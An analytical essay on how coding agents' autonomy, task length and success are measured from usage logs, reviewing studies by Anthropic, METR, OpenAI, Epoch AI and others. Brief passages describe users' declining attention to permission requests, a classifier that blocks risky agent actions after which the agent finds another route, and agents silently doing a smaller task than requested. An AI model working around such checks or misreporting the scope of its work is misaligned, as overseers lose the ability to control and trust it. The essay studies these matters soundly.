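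Suppose a company's agent works through the night on a database migration and sends 400 requests. If Anthropic samples one request in 100, its sample will include about four of them on average, and there is a 1% chance that it will include the final one. One sampled request may contain an edit to a function and another a failed test. A model judge could reasonably classify the four requests as separate small programming tasks, one of which failed, even though the agent completed a single job that would take a person a week.

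Each request may include a copy of earlier steps, because the model needs them as context, so an analyst can sometimes tell from a late request that the job is large. But that request won't show what happened afterwards, and the developer may have shortened the history to save money. Sampling by request also gives long runs more weight. A run with 400 requests is 400 times as likely to supply any given record as a run with one, and analysts can't correct for this using the data.

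Removing the minimum sizes wouldn't help here, because Anthropic never received the information that links requests from the same run. If developers attached the same identifier to every request in a run, Anthropic could measure how long other companies' agents work and how their tasks end, but it could also follow those customers' projects much more closely.

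## What do session length and human intervention say about an agent's autonomy?

An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it works without direction or supervision from a person. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic used Claude Code sessions to measure how long turns last, how often users let the agent act without approval, and how often they interrupt it. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

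### How long the agent works before it stops

In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

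Outside measurements also show that most turns are very short and a few are very long. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their coding agents' logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses companies' activity records from spring 2026, reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so its median is the lowest possible value and is not very informative.

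The 94 minutes also include time when the agent was idle. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish. In another, the agent ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Until August 2026, users who wanted Claude Code to run without approval requests had to turn them off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

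Anthropic explains the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. Someone who reviews each command can reject a bad one before it runs, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it midway. For example, a new user might reject 8 commands and interrupt the agent 5 times in 100 turns. After switching to auto-approval, the same user might interrupt 9 times in 100 turns. Interruptions would nearly double, but the user would step in 9 times instead of 13.

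Some of the rise in auto-approval may also be a selection effect. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the study on February 18. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, so the curve doesn't show how much an ordinary user's habits change with experience.

Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models get less human supervision on harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

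The agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's classification, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request and 12% to ask for missing credentials or access. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 14% of interruptions, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, so an interruption doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake.

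Turns are also shorter when the agent stops to ask a question. In the invoice example, the agent's first turn ended after six minutes because it asked about old invoices. A model that got better at noticing ambiguous requests could therefore have shorter turns. More questions aren't necessarily an improvement, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments.

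Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while it asked for clarification in about 3%. The difference may come from the users, who were early adopters working on public code, or from a narrower definition of clarification. More importantly, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts once the turn was over, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These responses were roughly ten times as common as interruptions, so counting only interruptions misses most user corrections.

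### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they have in practice. Its main evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose steadily. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic infers that growing user trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. If so, existing models could have worked for longer than they did.

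But a better model could also produce a smooth curve. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads a sudden jump over a week. People also switch to a new model at different times and need practice before they give it bigger jobs. If a release eventually adds 20 minutes to the longest turns and users take eight weeks to adapt, the curve might rise by two or three minutes a week.

Plotting each model separately is a better test. Jellyfish Research did this for two models. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes, while the figure for the newer Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish Research concludes that the new model extended how long agents can run, but the final figure is within the older model's range, so the peak may have come from enthusiasts trying out their largest projects.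 Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* also describes a rebound in Anthropic's curve when Opus 4.6 came out in February. Releases therefore seem to matter more than the smooth rise in autumn suggests, although neither observation separates the effect of the model from the effect of who tries it first.

A change in the mix of users could raise the 99.9th percentile even if the models and each user's habits stayed the same. Suppose 20% of expert users' turns last more than 25 minutes and 10% last more than 45, while nobody else's turns reach 25. If experts account for 0.5% of all turns, one turn in a thousand lasts more than 25 minutes. If their share doubles to 1%, one in a thousand lasts more than 45. The 99.9th percentile rises from 25 to 45 minutes, while the median barely moves.

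An influx of beginners would shorten the longest turns. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suggests this as one reason for the decline in those turns. It could test this explanation by grouping users by the month they joined and tracking each group over time.

The end of the holidays is another possible reason for the decline. Anthropic suggests that people may have gone from hobby projects back to more narrowly defined tasks at work. If so, some of December's growth was temporary. But the holidays can't explain why the longest turns were already growing in October and November.

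Changes to the product are harder to rule out, because Anthropic improves Claude Code daily, and such changes can have large effects. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a later period of about two months, in spring 2026, when three faults in the software around the models made results worse. On March 26, for example, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anyone looking only at usage figures could have mistaken this for a weaker model.

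Anthropic warns against comparing turn lengths directly with METR's time horizons, but still takes the two together as a sign that agents work less autonomously in practice than they could. The comparison depends heavily on the agent's speed. If the agent works ten times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of running time covers seven hours of human work, which is beyond Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours. If it works three times as fast, 42 minutes covers about two hours. Baumann and colleagues' claim that 55-minute turns fall well below METR's 12-hour estimate has the same problem. The short median turn isn't evidence of a gap either, since someone who wants to rename a variable doesn't need an agent to work for hours.

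The remaining evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests staff were giving the agent more freedom without getting worse results. But Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in that period. If the models improved and staff gave them more freedom at the same pace, there may never have been much unused capability. An experiment could settle this by encouraging a random half of users to let the same model run for longer. If those users delegated larger tasks and the success rate didn't fall, that would show the model could already do more than users had been asking of it.

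### Why running time is a poor measure of capability

A turn's running time depends on how many steps the agent takes, how long each step takes and how many agents share the work. Roughly:

running time ≈ (number of steps × average time per step) ÷ number of agents working in parallel

Suppose an agent repairs a billing system in 60 steps of 20 seconds each, or 20 minutes. A better model makes fewer false starts and works faster, so it finishes in 40 steps of 15 seconds each, or 10 minutes. The better model would look less autonomous in a chart of turn lengths, even though it did the same repair, which would take a person three hours. If it split the work evenly between two agents, the time would fall to 5 minutes, plus a little time to combine their results.

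Running time can change even when the model stays the same. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output takes up 15 of the 20 seconds in each step, fast mode shortens the step to 11 seconds and the 60-step repair to 11 minutes. Waiting for a half-hour test suite would lengthen the 20-minute repair to 50 minutes without making it harder.

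Comparisons between models show that running time can be misleading. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents revised programs for robots after receiving feedback. DeepSeek V4 had the longest sessions, with a median of 29 minutes, and its success rate rose by 6 points. GPT-6 Sol's success rate rose by 20 points in sessions of about 3 minutes.

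Counting steps removes differences in speed, but step counts are also hard to interpret. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112% depending on the agent. But when they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

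Both results can be true because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, while better agents tend to be more thorough. The invented figures below illustrate this for equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, always succeeds | 60 steps, succeeds half the time |
| Weak agent | 25 steps, succeeds half the time | 50 steps, always fails |

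Each agent's failures are longer on average than its successes. The strong agent averages 60 steps when it fails and 40 when it succeeds, and the weak agent averages about 42 and 25. But when the runs are grouped by task, the successes are longer. They average about 28 steps on the easy task, compared with 25 for failures, and 60 on the hard task, compared with about 53.

The agent's actions were more informative than the number of steps it took. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeeded more often if they read the code before editing it and spent more of the run on testing. Their data has only one run per agent on each task, so it can't show how much results vary by chance. But it does allow a comparison of different agents on the same task, which deployment data rarely allows because users seldom give the same task to several agents. The length of a 40-minute turn in a log isn't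 enough on its own to tell whether the task was hard, the agent was careful or the agent was stuck.

### What fewer interventions can mean

A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the agent has improved, that the tasks have become easier or that people are paying less attention. For interventions that correct a mistake:

interventions per session = mistakes per session × share of mistakes the user corrects

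If Anthropic's staff corrected 60% of the agent's mistakes, 5.4 interventions per session would correspond to 9 mistakes. The later figure of 3.3 could mean that the agent made 5.5 mistakes and staff still corrected 60% of them, or that it still made 9 and staff corrected only 37%. Even if mistakes did fall from 9 to 5.5, easier tasks might be the reason.

Given the higher success rate, a better agent is the most likely explanation for Anthropic's internal figures. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the intervention figure is an average per session. Claude also judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

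There is good evidence that users' attention to permission requests can decline. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, which may explain the low overall rate but not the decline, since the stakes were low throughout.

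Anthropic used these results to justify a change that makes later usage data hard to compare with the February study. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The share of sessions without manual approval used to reflect users' choices but now largely reflects the default. Human interventions may also become less frequent because the classifier blocks some actions that users would otherwise have stopped.

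Random assignment can help show whether people intervene less because the agent is better or for some other reason. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Meta. The Wink program monitors a coding agent and sends it advice when the agent ignores instructions, gets stuck in a loop or misuses a tool. Users don't see the advice. For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for a random half of its agent traffic. In that half, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens.

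Easier tasks can't explain this difference, because randomisation gives both halves a similar mix of tasks and engineers. If the engineers became less watchful as the agent improved, that too would be an effect of Wink. Nanda and colleagues also found that running time fell by 4.3%, although this could be chance (p = 0.073). If the effect is real, the improved agent needed less help and finished sooner, so it would have looked less autonomous in a study of turn lengths.

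Companies could use the same method to compare an old model with a new one. To measure users' attention, they could plant a known fault, as in the experiment with paid testers, or check how often users later undo work they had accepted. To find out whether tasks have become easier, companies would need to estimate difficulty from the request alone, because a smooth run can make a hard task look easy.

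### Actions, decisions and parallel agents

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting what the agent does after each prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to around ten actions on average. The average was more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, and more than 500 in one session in 2,300.

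This measure doesn't depend on how fast the model generates text or how long the tests take. It still gives more efficient models lower scores, since the better model in the billing example would score 40 instead of 60. It also depends on the tools, because changing ten files with one script counts as one action, while editing them separately counts as ten.

Anthropic also tried to measure who makes the decisions. A model judge listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and when the work is finished). They made only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). In the invoice session, the developer decided whether to correct old invoices and the agent decided which files to edit.

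Claude took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. It also took more actions per prompt for users who knew the subject well, about 12 for experts compared with five for novices. This difference held after Anthropic accounted for the type of work, the value of the task and the user's occupation.

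The share of decisions an agent makes is closer to the ordinary meaning of autonomy than the length of its turns. A long project isn't necessarily evidence of long autonomous work. A person might spend a week building an application with an agent in 100 short turns and make most of the plans themselves. The finished application is evidence of what the two can do together, but not of whether the agent could have planned the work alone. When the agent does most of the planning, the evidence is still ambiguous, because users may leave decisions to it out of trust or because they haven't thought about what they want.

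OpenAI's data on Codex adds another complication, since one person can run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues added up the time each user's agents were active in a day, including pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses. They counted overlapping turns separately, so the total can exceed 24 hours. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent activity. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock and 88% more than in early April.

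These totals measure how much work people delegate, not how long the agent can work on one task. Three agents working all day on large projects would total about 71 hours, but so would 852 five-minute jobs. The number of agents running at once also doesn't show how long each can work on a task. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI employees ran five or more at once at some point in a week, while 10.7% never ran two together, compared with about two-thirds of users outside the company.

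The contrast between OpenAI's staff and its customers is still better evidence of a deployment overhang than the smooth curve in Anthropic's study, because it compares people using the same product in the same week. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined how people used agents, usage should look similar wherever the same model is available. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and get training and tips from colleagues, so customers could probably delegate more if they had the same advantages. It is uncertain how much more, because the two groups do different work and the activity totals don't show whether the extra runs succeeded.

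## Can logs show how long the delegated tasks would take a person?

To compare real use with time horizons, researchers need to know how long each task would take a person, so they have a model judge estimate this from the log. The estimates can distinguish a ten-minute task from a day's work. They are much less reliable for counting how many tasks exceed a given length, and most published figures are such counts.

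### What the judge reads and what it leaves out

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) set out the method that later studies adapted. They gave Claude 100,000 chatbot conversations and asked how many hours the work in each would take a competent professional who already had the necessary skills, background and tools. Claude's estimates averaged 1.4 hours. Claude sometimes estimated that a programming task would take several years, so they used medians to limit the effect of such answers.

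METR adapted the method to coding agents in February 2026. Agent transcripts are long, so GPT-4o first summarises what the agent did after each human message and keeps the code changes in full. GPT-5 then estimates how long an experienced engineer who knows the project would need to produce the part of the output that succeeded.

Most of the instructions are about what to leave out. Work that the user rejected counts as zero minutes. If the user asks for one thing and then switches to another, only the second counts. The judge ignores agent overhead, such as configuring extra agents or searching for an earlier session, because an engineer working alone would have none of it. It also ignores trivial bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed. In the invoice session, the judge should count finding the faulty tax rule, correcting it and testing it, but not the change to the shared library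 that the developer made the agent undo.

The overhead of managing agents is a growing part of the logs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls this overhead "meta-work", a category that includes building tools to keep track of agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of the company's interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If a judge counted it as ordinary software work, its estimates of human time would rise partly because people were spending more effort managing agents.

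Judges also differ in how they treat the user's own contribution. In *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, describes a judge that credits only the work the user hadn't already done. If the developer tells the agent which tax rule is wrong, this judge leaves out the time needed to find it. METR's instructions have no such rule, so the same session might be estimated at three hours with METR's judge and one hour with Cognition's. Cognition's rule is better for measuring what the agent did itself.

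### How well the estimates match people's

METR checked its judge against 34 human estimates of how long tasks would take a person. Four staff members made estimates for 26 of their own sessions, and one person made eight more from the finished code and the issues it addressed. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

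Estimated hours can correlate strongly with actual hours and still be wrong. Suppose three tasks take people one, two and four hours, and a judge estimates three, six and twelve. The log correlation is exactly 1, but every estimate is three times the actual time.

Such errors occur in both directions. METR's judge gave longer times than people did for most of the 34 sessions. Cognition's judge initially gave times that were too short, so Cognition had to roughly double them. It had asked 126 customers' engineers about 258 sessions. On the 233 sessions it had not used to develop the judge, the corrected estimates had a log correlation of 0.74 with the engineers' answers, and about half were within a factor of two of them.

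Those answers were guesses too. Recorded times are a harder test, and Tamkin and McCrory used them for 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each ticket's title and description, and its estimates had a log correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times. The developers' own advance estimates had a correlation of 0.67. METR points out that its 0.83 is higher than the developers' 0.67, but the comparison is misleading because the 0.83 measures agreement with people's guesses, not with recorded times.

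Models estimate human completion times more accurately for self-contained problems. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the time horizons of models that answer without written reasoning, compares model estimates with real human times on 20 benchmarks. With the best prompt, the estimates were off by a factor of about 1.7 on average. The study carries this uncertainty through to its final results, which few analyses of deployment data do.

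Cognition argues that individual errors cancel out over many sessions. That works for an average or, with a correction, for a total, but not for the number of tasks above a threshold, because there are usually many more tasks just below the threshold than above it. Suppose users delegate 100 four-hour tasks and 20 twelve-hour tasks. If the judge estimates eight hours or more for 15 of the four-hour tasks and less than eight hours for 5 of the twelve-hour tasks, it will report 30 tasks of eight hours or more, though only 15 of them are that long. A larger sample would have the same proportion of errors.

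The bias can also go in the opposite direction. On the software tickets, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, which would make some of the longest work look shorter than it was.

### Time savings at METR

METR wanted the estimates in order to calculate how much time its staff saved:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time the person spent with AI

METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who typed in 12 such periods counts as having spent two hours, even if several agents were running at once. If the judge estimated the day's output at ten hours, the factor would be 5.

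Seven technical staff supplied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. The central estimates of their factors ran from 2.1 to 11.6, and the range widened to about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for day-to-day variation. They all used the same product in the same month, so most of that spread must come from the people and their tasks. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5.

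Amy Deng, the METR researcher behind the method, calls these factors a soft upper bound on uplift, for several reasons. The judge tends to count a task as successful when a user leaves without complaining. It also scores each session separately, so it can count the same work twice if the user starts again in a new session. METR's staff are specialists, who would often be faster than the generic engineer in the prompt. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. The denominator is also probably too small, since someone who spends 20 minutes reading the agent's code without typing adds nothing to it. When Deng asked several colleagues to estimate their own speed-up, every answer was below the figure calculated from the transcripts.

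An estimate of total human time also doesn't show whether a task is one long chain of steps or many short, independent jobs. In the most extreme session in the data, one person sent two messages, and the judge put the result at 785 minutes of human work, or about 13 hours. The request was to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which works out at 34 minutes per tool. An agent could do this as 23 separate half-hour jobs, where a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. A 13-hour repair in which each step depends on the last would be much harder.

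### What Codex users ask for

Johnston and colleagues studied a 0.1% random sample of individual Codex accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. In December 2025, 2.1% of active users sent at least one request that a judge estimated would take a person at least eight hours. In May 2026, 25.6% did. For requests of at least one hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, describes these estimates as "directional rather than exact".

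The judge was GPT-5 mini, a small model. It was prompted to estimate the minutes of active work that an experienced human would need to complete the user's request without AI. The prompt excludes waiting, approvals, software builds and the agent's running time, and sets the estimate to zero if there is no substantive request. The judge was not prompted to assess whether the agent did the work.

To validate the judge, Johnston and colleagues ran it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. These results support their conclusion that the judge can distinguish simple tasks from complicated ones. But because contest problems are self-contained and meant to be solved within a few hours, this test can't show whether the judge is accurate for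 tasks that take about eight hours, or for a request like "finish the migration", whose size depends on code that the request doesn't describe.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem than the judge. If a share p of all requests is long and a user makes n requests in a month, the chance that at least one is long is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, a user who makes 3 requests has a 3% chance of being counted, and one who makes 30 has a 26% chance. This nearly matches the reported rise, even though the tasks haven't changed. Mistakes by the judge add up in the same way. If it wrongly rates one in 200 short requests as longer than eight hours, 14% of people who make 30 short requests will be counted as having delegated a task that long.

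Johnston and colleagues don't report the number of requests per user, but their two thresholds allow a rough check. If everyone makes the same number of requests and the mix of tasks is constant, the formula implies that requests per user would have had to grow 2.8-fold to explain the rise at the one-hour threshold and 14-fold to explain the rise at the eight-hour threshold. Under these assumptions, growth in requests can't explain both rises. Growth of 2.8-fold would have raised the eight-hour share only to about 6%, and reaching 25.6% would also require requests that long to become about five times as common.

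The check is less decisive because users differ widely in how much they use an agent. In a model where a small minority makes most of the requests (a negative binomial distribution with a shape parameter of 0.25), more requests could explain both rises, but only if requests per user grew about 26-fold. Nothing published suggests growth on that scale. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) reports that about half of users were running more than one task at once on a given day, up from under a third in mid-April. A stricter count by Johnston and colleagues found only about a third of users doing so over a week in June. The requests therefore probably did get larger, though by much less than the twelvefold rise in the headline figure.

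Requests may have grown larger because the mix of users changed, rather than because existing users came to trust the agent with more. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, so fewer than a fifth of those active at the start of June could have been active at the start of January. Many of the newcomers weren't developers. Help Net Security reports that among knowledge workers, labelling data made up most of the data analysis and was growing fastest. Labelling 1,000 records at 30 seconds each would take a person more than eight hours, but no single step is difficult.

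In May, the first request in a thread was also more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. Users tend to hand over the main job at the start and then ask for smaller changes. Someone who starts a new thread for each job is therefore more likely to make a long request than someone who sends the same number of messages in one thread.

That comparison uses the share of turns above each threshold, which doesn't rise just because people make more requests. Johnston and colleagues published that share only for May. The same calculation for December would show directly whether requests had become larger, and following people who used Codex in both months would remove the effect of new users.

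### Full days of work in the Codex repository

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to finished code. OpenAI develops Codex in public, so anyone can see its merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project has accepted. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each change's title, description, commit messages and a sample of the code, then estimated how long one engineer who knew the code would need without AI. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates, divided it evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

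| Quarter | Days of work in the data | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a normal working day, so the last column is evidence that AI did much of the work. The 2.0% at the start of the rise to 8.2% is a weak baseline because it represents only two of 101 days. The later quarters have more data and show a steeper increase.

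The three judges ranked the changes almost identically, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but disagreed about the hours. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Errors in the hours can greatly change the share of days above a threshold. If the combined estimates were half the true values, the 12-hour column would show the share of days with at least 24 hours of work. The latest figure for that share would then be 25.1% instead of 8.2%. The share would still have grown since the third quarter of 2025, but about 3.5-fold instead of 12-fold.

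Epoch AI tested the judges on 20 changes with more reasoning and then with access to the full code, and the estimates hardly moved. This shows that the estimates are stable, but Epoch AI had no human estimates to check whether they are correct. It notes that METR's validation doesn't apply to its own judges, because METR's judge read whole transcripts. Finished code can hide a lot of effort, since a two-line correction may follow hours of investigation. Cognition found that its judge did worse when it saw only the agent's edits.

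As with Codex running time, a daily total doesn't show how long each task was, since a dozen two-hour changes add up to 24 hours just as one 24-hour change does. A single 60-hour change spread evenly over three days counts as only 20 hours a day, so it never reaches the threshold. Epoch AI presents the results as an upper bound on time saved, and they are better evidence of that than of how long a task an agent can complete.

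### Requested, attempted and completed length

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a shop's billing system to new software, which would take a person 40 hours (the requested length). The agent stops after working on the database and the invoices, which would take a person 24 hours (the attempted length). Only the database works, and that part would take a person 10 hours (the completed length). A log could be used to estimate any of these lengths, and published studies measure different ones.

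| Study | What the judge reads | What the hours measure |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | The user's request in a Codex conversation | Requested work |
| METR | A shortened transcript of the session | Completed work, if the user didn't object |
| Cognition | The full record of the session | Completed work, minus what the user had already worked out |
| Epoch AI | The accepted code change | Completed work, added up by day |

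None of them measures attempted length separately, although doing so would help distinguish an agent that tries the whole task and fails from one that does a smaller task without saying so. Requested length is especially easy to inflate, because a user can ask for a complete social network in one sentence and be satisfied with a demonstration that would take a programmer an afternoon.

OpenAI's November 2026 update on its own researchers' agents comes closest to linking requests with results. From March to October, estimated success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose a researcher delegated ten three-hour tasks and ten six-hour tasks in each of those months. A chart of requests would show 90 hours of tasks both times, even though the tasks the agent finished without help would rise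 from about 15 hours to about 35.

A person can also help an agent finish a task it couldn't finish alone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* says that when OpenAI reported on the same kind of work in September, tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention more than half the time. Many of those tasks may have ended well, but their full length would then reflect what the person and the agent completed together, rather than what the agent can do alone.

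The length of completed work is not enough to estimate a time horizon. METR's judge counts a failed 20-hour task as zero minutes, which makes sense for calculating time saved, but a time horizon estimate has to count it as a failure at 20 hours. If failures are left out, every remaining task is a success, and the success rate never falls to 50% at any length. The judge would have to estimate each task's length from the request and the code before the agent began, and someone would then have to determine separately whether the agent succeeded.

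## How can anyone tell whether the agent succeeded?

At the end of the invoice session, the developer read the agent's report and closed the window without replying. The tax may now be correct, or it may still be wrong for customers abroad, which nobody will notice until the accounts are due. The developer may also have disliked the repair and replaced it by hand. The log would be the same in each case because it doesn't contain ground truth, a reliable record of whether the agent did the task correctly.

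Even a close reading of the log may not show whether the agent succeeded. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Failed work can also look correct in a transcript. Among the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 that none of 19 agents solved, although each needs a change of at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file on all 12 and edited it on 10, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have believed the repairs worked. The benchmark's tests showed that they didn't, but most real sessions have no such tests.

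Some failures never enter the data. The public SWE-chat collection misses sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the logging tool saves a session only with a commit. A model judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero. A company's own logs do include abandoned sessions, but they can look the same whether the user gave up or was satisfied and said nothing.

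### Silence, approval and passing tests

Analysts have to rely on indirect signs of success. From weakest to strongest, these are the user moving on to other work, explicit approval, passing tests, a commit or merged change, and code that survives later revision. The stronger signs generally take longer to appear and exist for fewer sessions. For example, a session in which the agent only explains how a program works produces no code to test or merge.

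Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a language model read how users respond to the agent's work. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz write that a user moving on to the next feature is a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in an error message is a reliable sign of failure. This method suits Cursor's purpose of comparing two versions of its software on similar users. Users who don't report a failure are probably about as common in both groups, so their effect on the comparison largely cancels out.

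Errors in inferring success from what users do next don't cancel out in an absolute success rate. Someone who starts the next feature may not have tried the last one, and someone who leaves may have given up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found that 19% of those with novice users failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Explicit approval is better evidence, but users often give it before they have used the result, and some give it more readily than others. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, which depends partly on users confirming that they got what they wanted. Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to confirm it.

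Test results don't depend on the user's habits, but tests cover only the cases someone thought of. If the web shop's tests contain no foreign customers, they will pass whether or not the agent handled foreign tax correctly. If the agent wrote the tests itself, a misunderstanding of the tax rules could appear in both the repair and the tests.

### Merged code and code that lasts

A commit shows that the developer chose to save the code. In SWE-chat, developers committed 59.4% of the lines that agents produced, although the model judge gave 87.5% of sessions a score of at least 50. These figures are compatible because a session can end well after several discarded drafts. Developers deleted most of the discarded lines, and few of them returned in another form. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that the code had disappeared completely in 92.

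A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better work. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote virtually all the committed code, and 55.9% where both contributed. But an automated scanner found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the shared ones. Developers who leave all the writing to an agent may also check less of the code.

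Merge rates depend on how each agent submits its work. By October 20, 2025, GitHub projects had merged 86.6% of pull requests from Codex and 63.2% of those from GitHub's Copilot. Excluding draft pull requests raises Copilot's rate to 93.1%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users tend to revise the work privately before they open a pull request, while Copilot opens one early and revises it in public.

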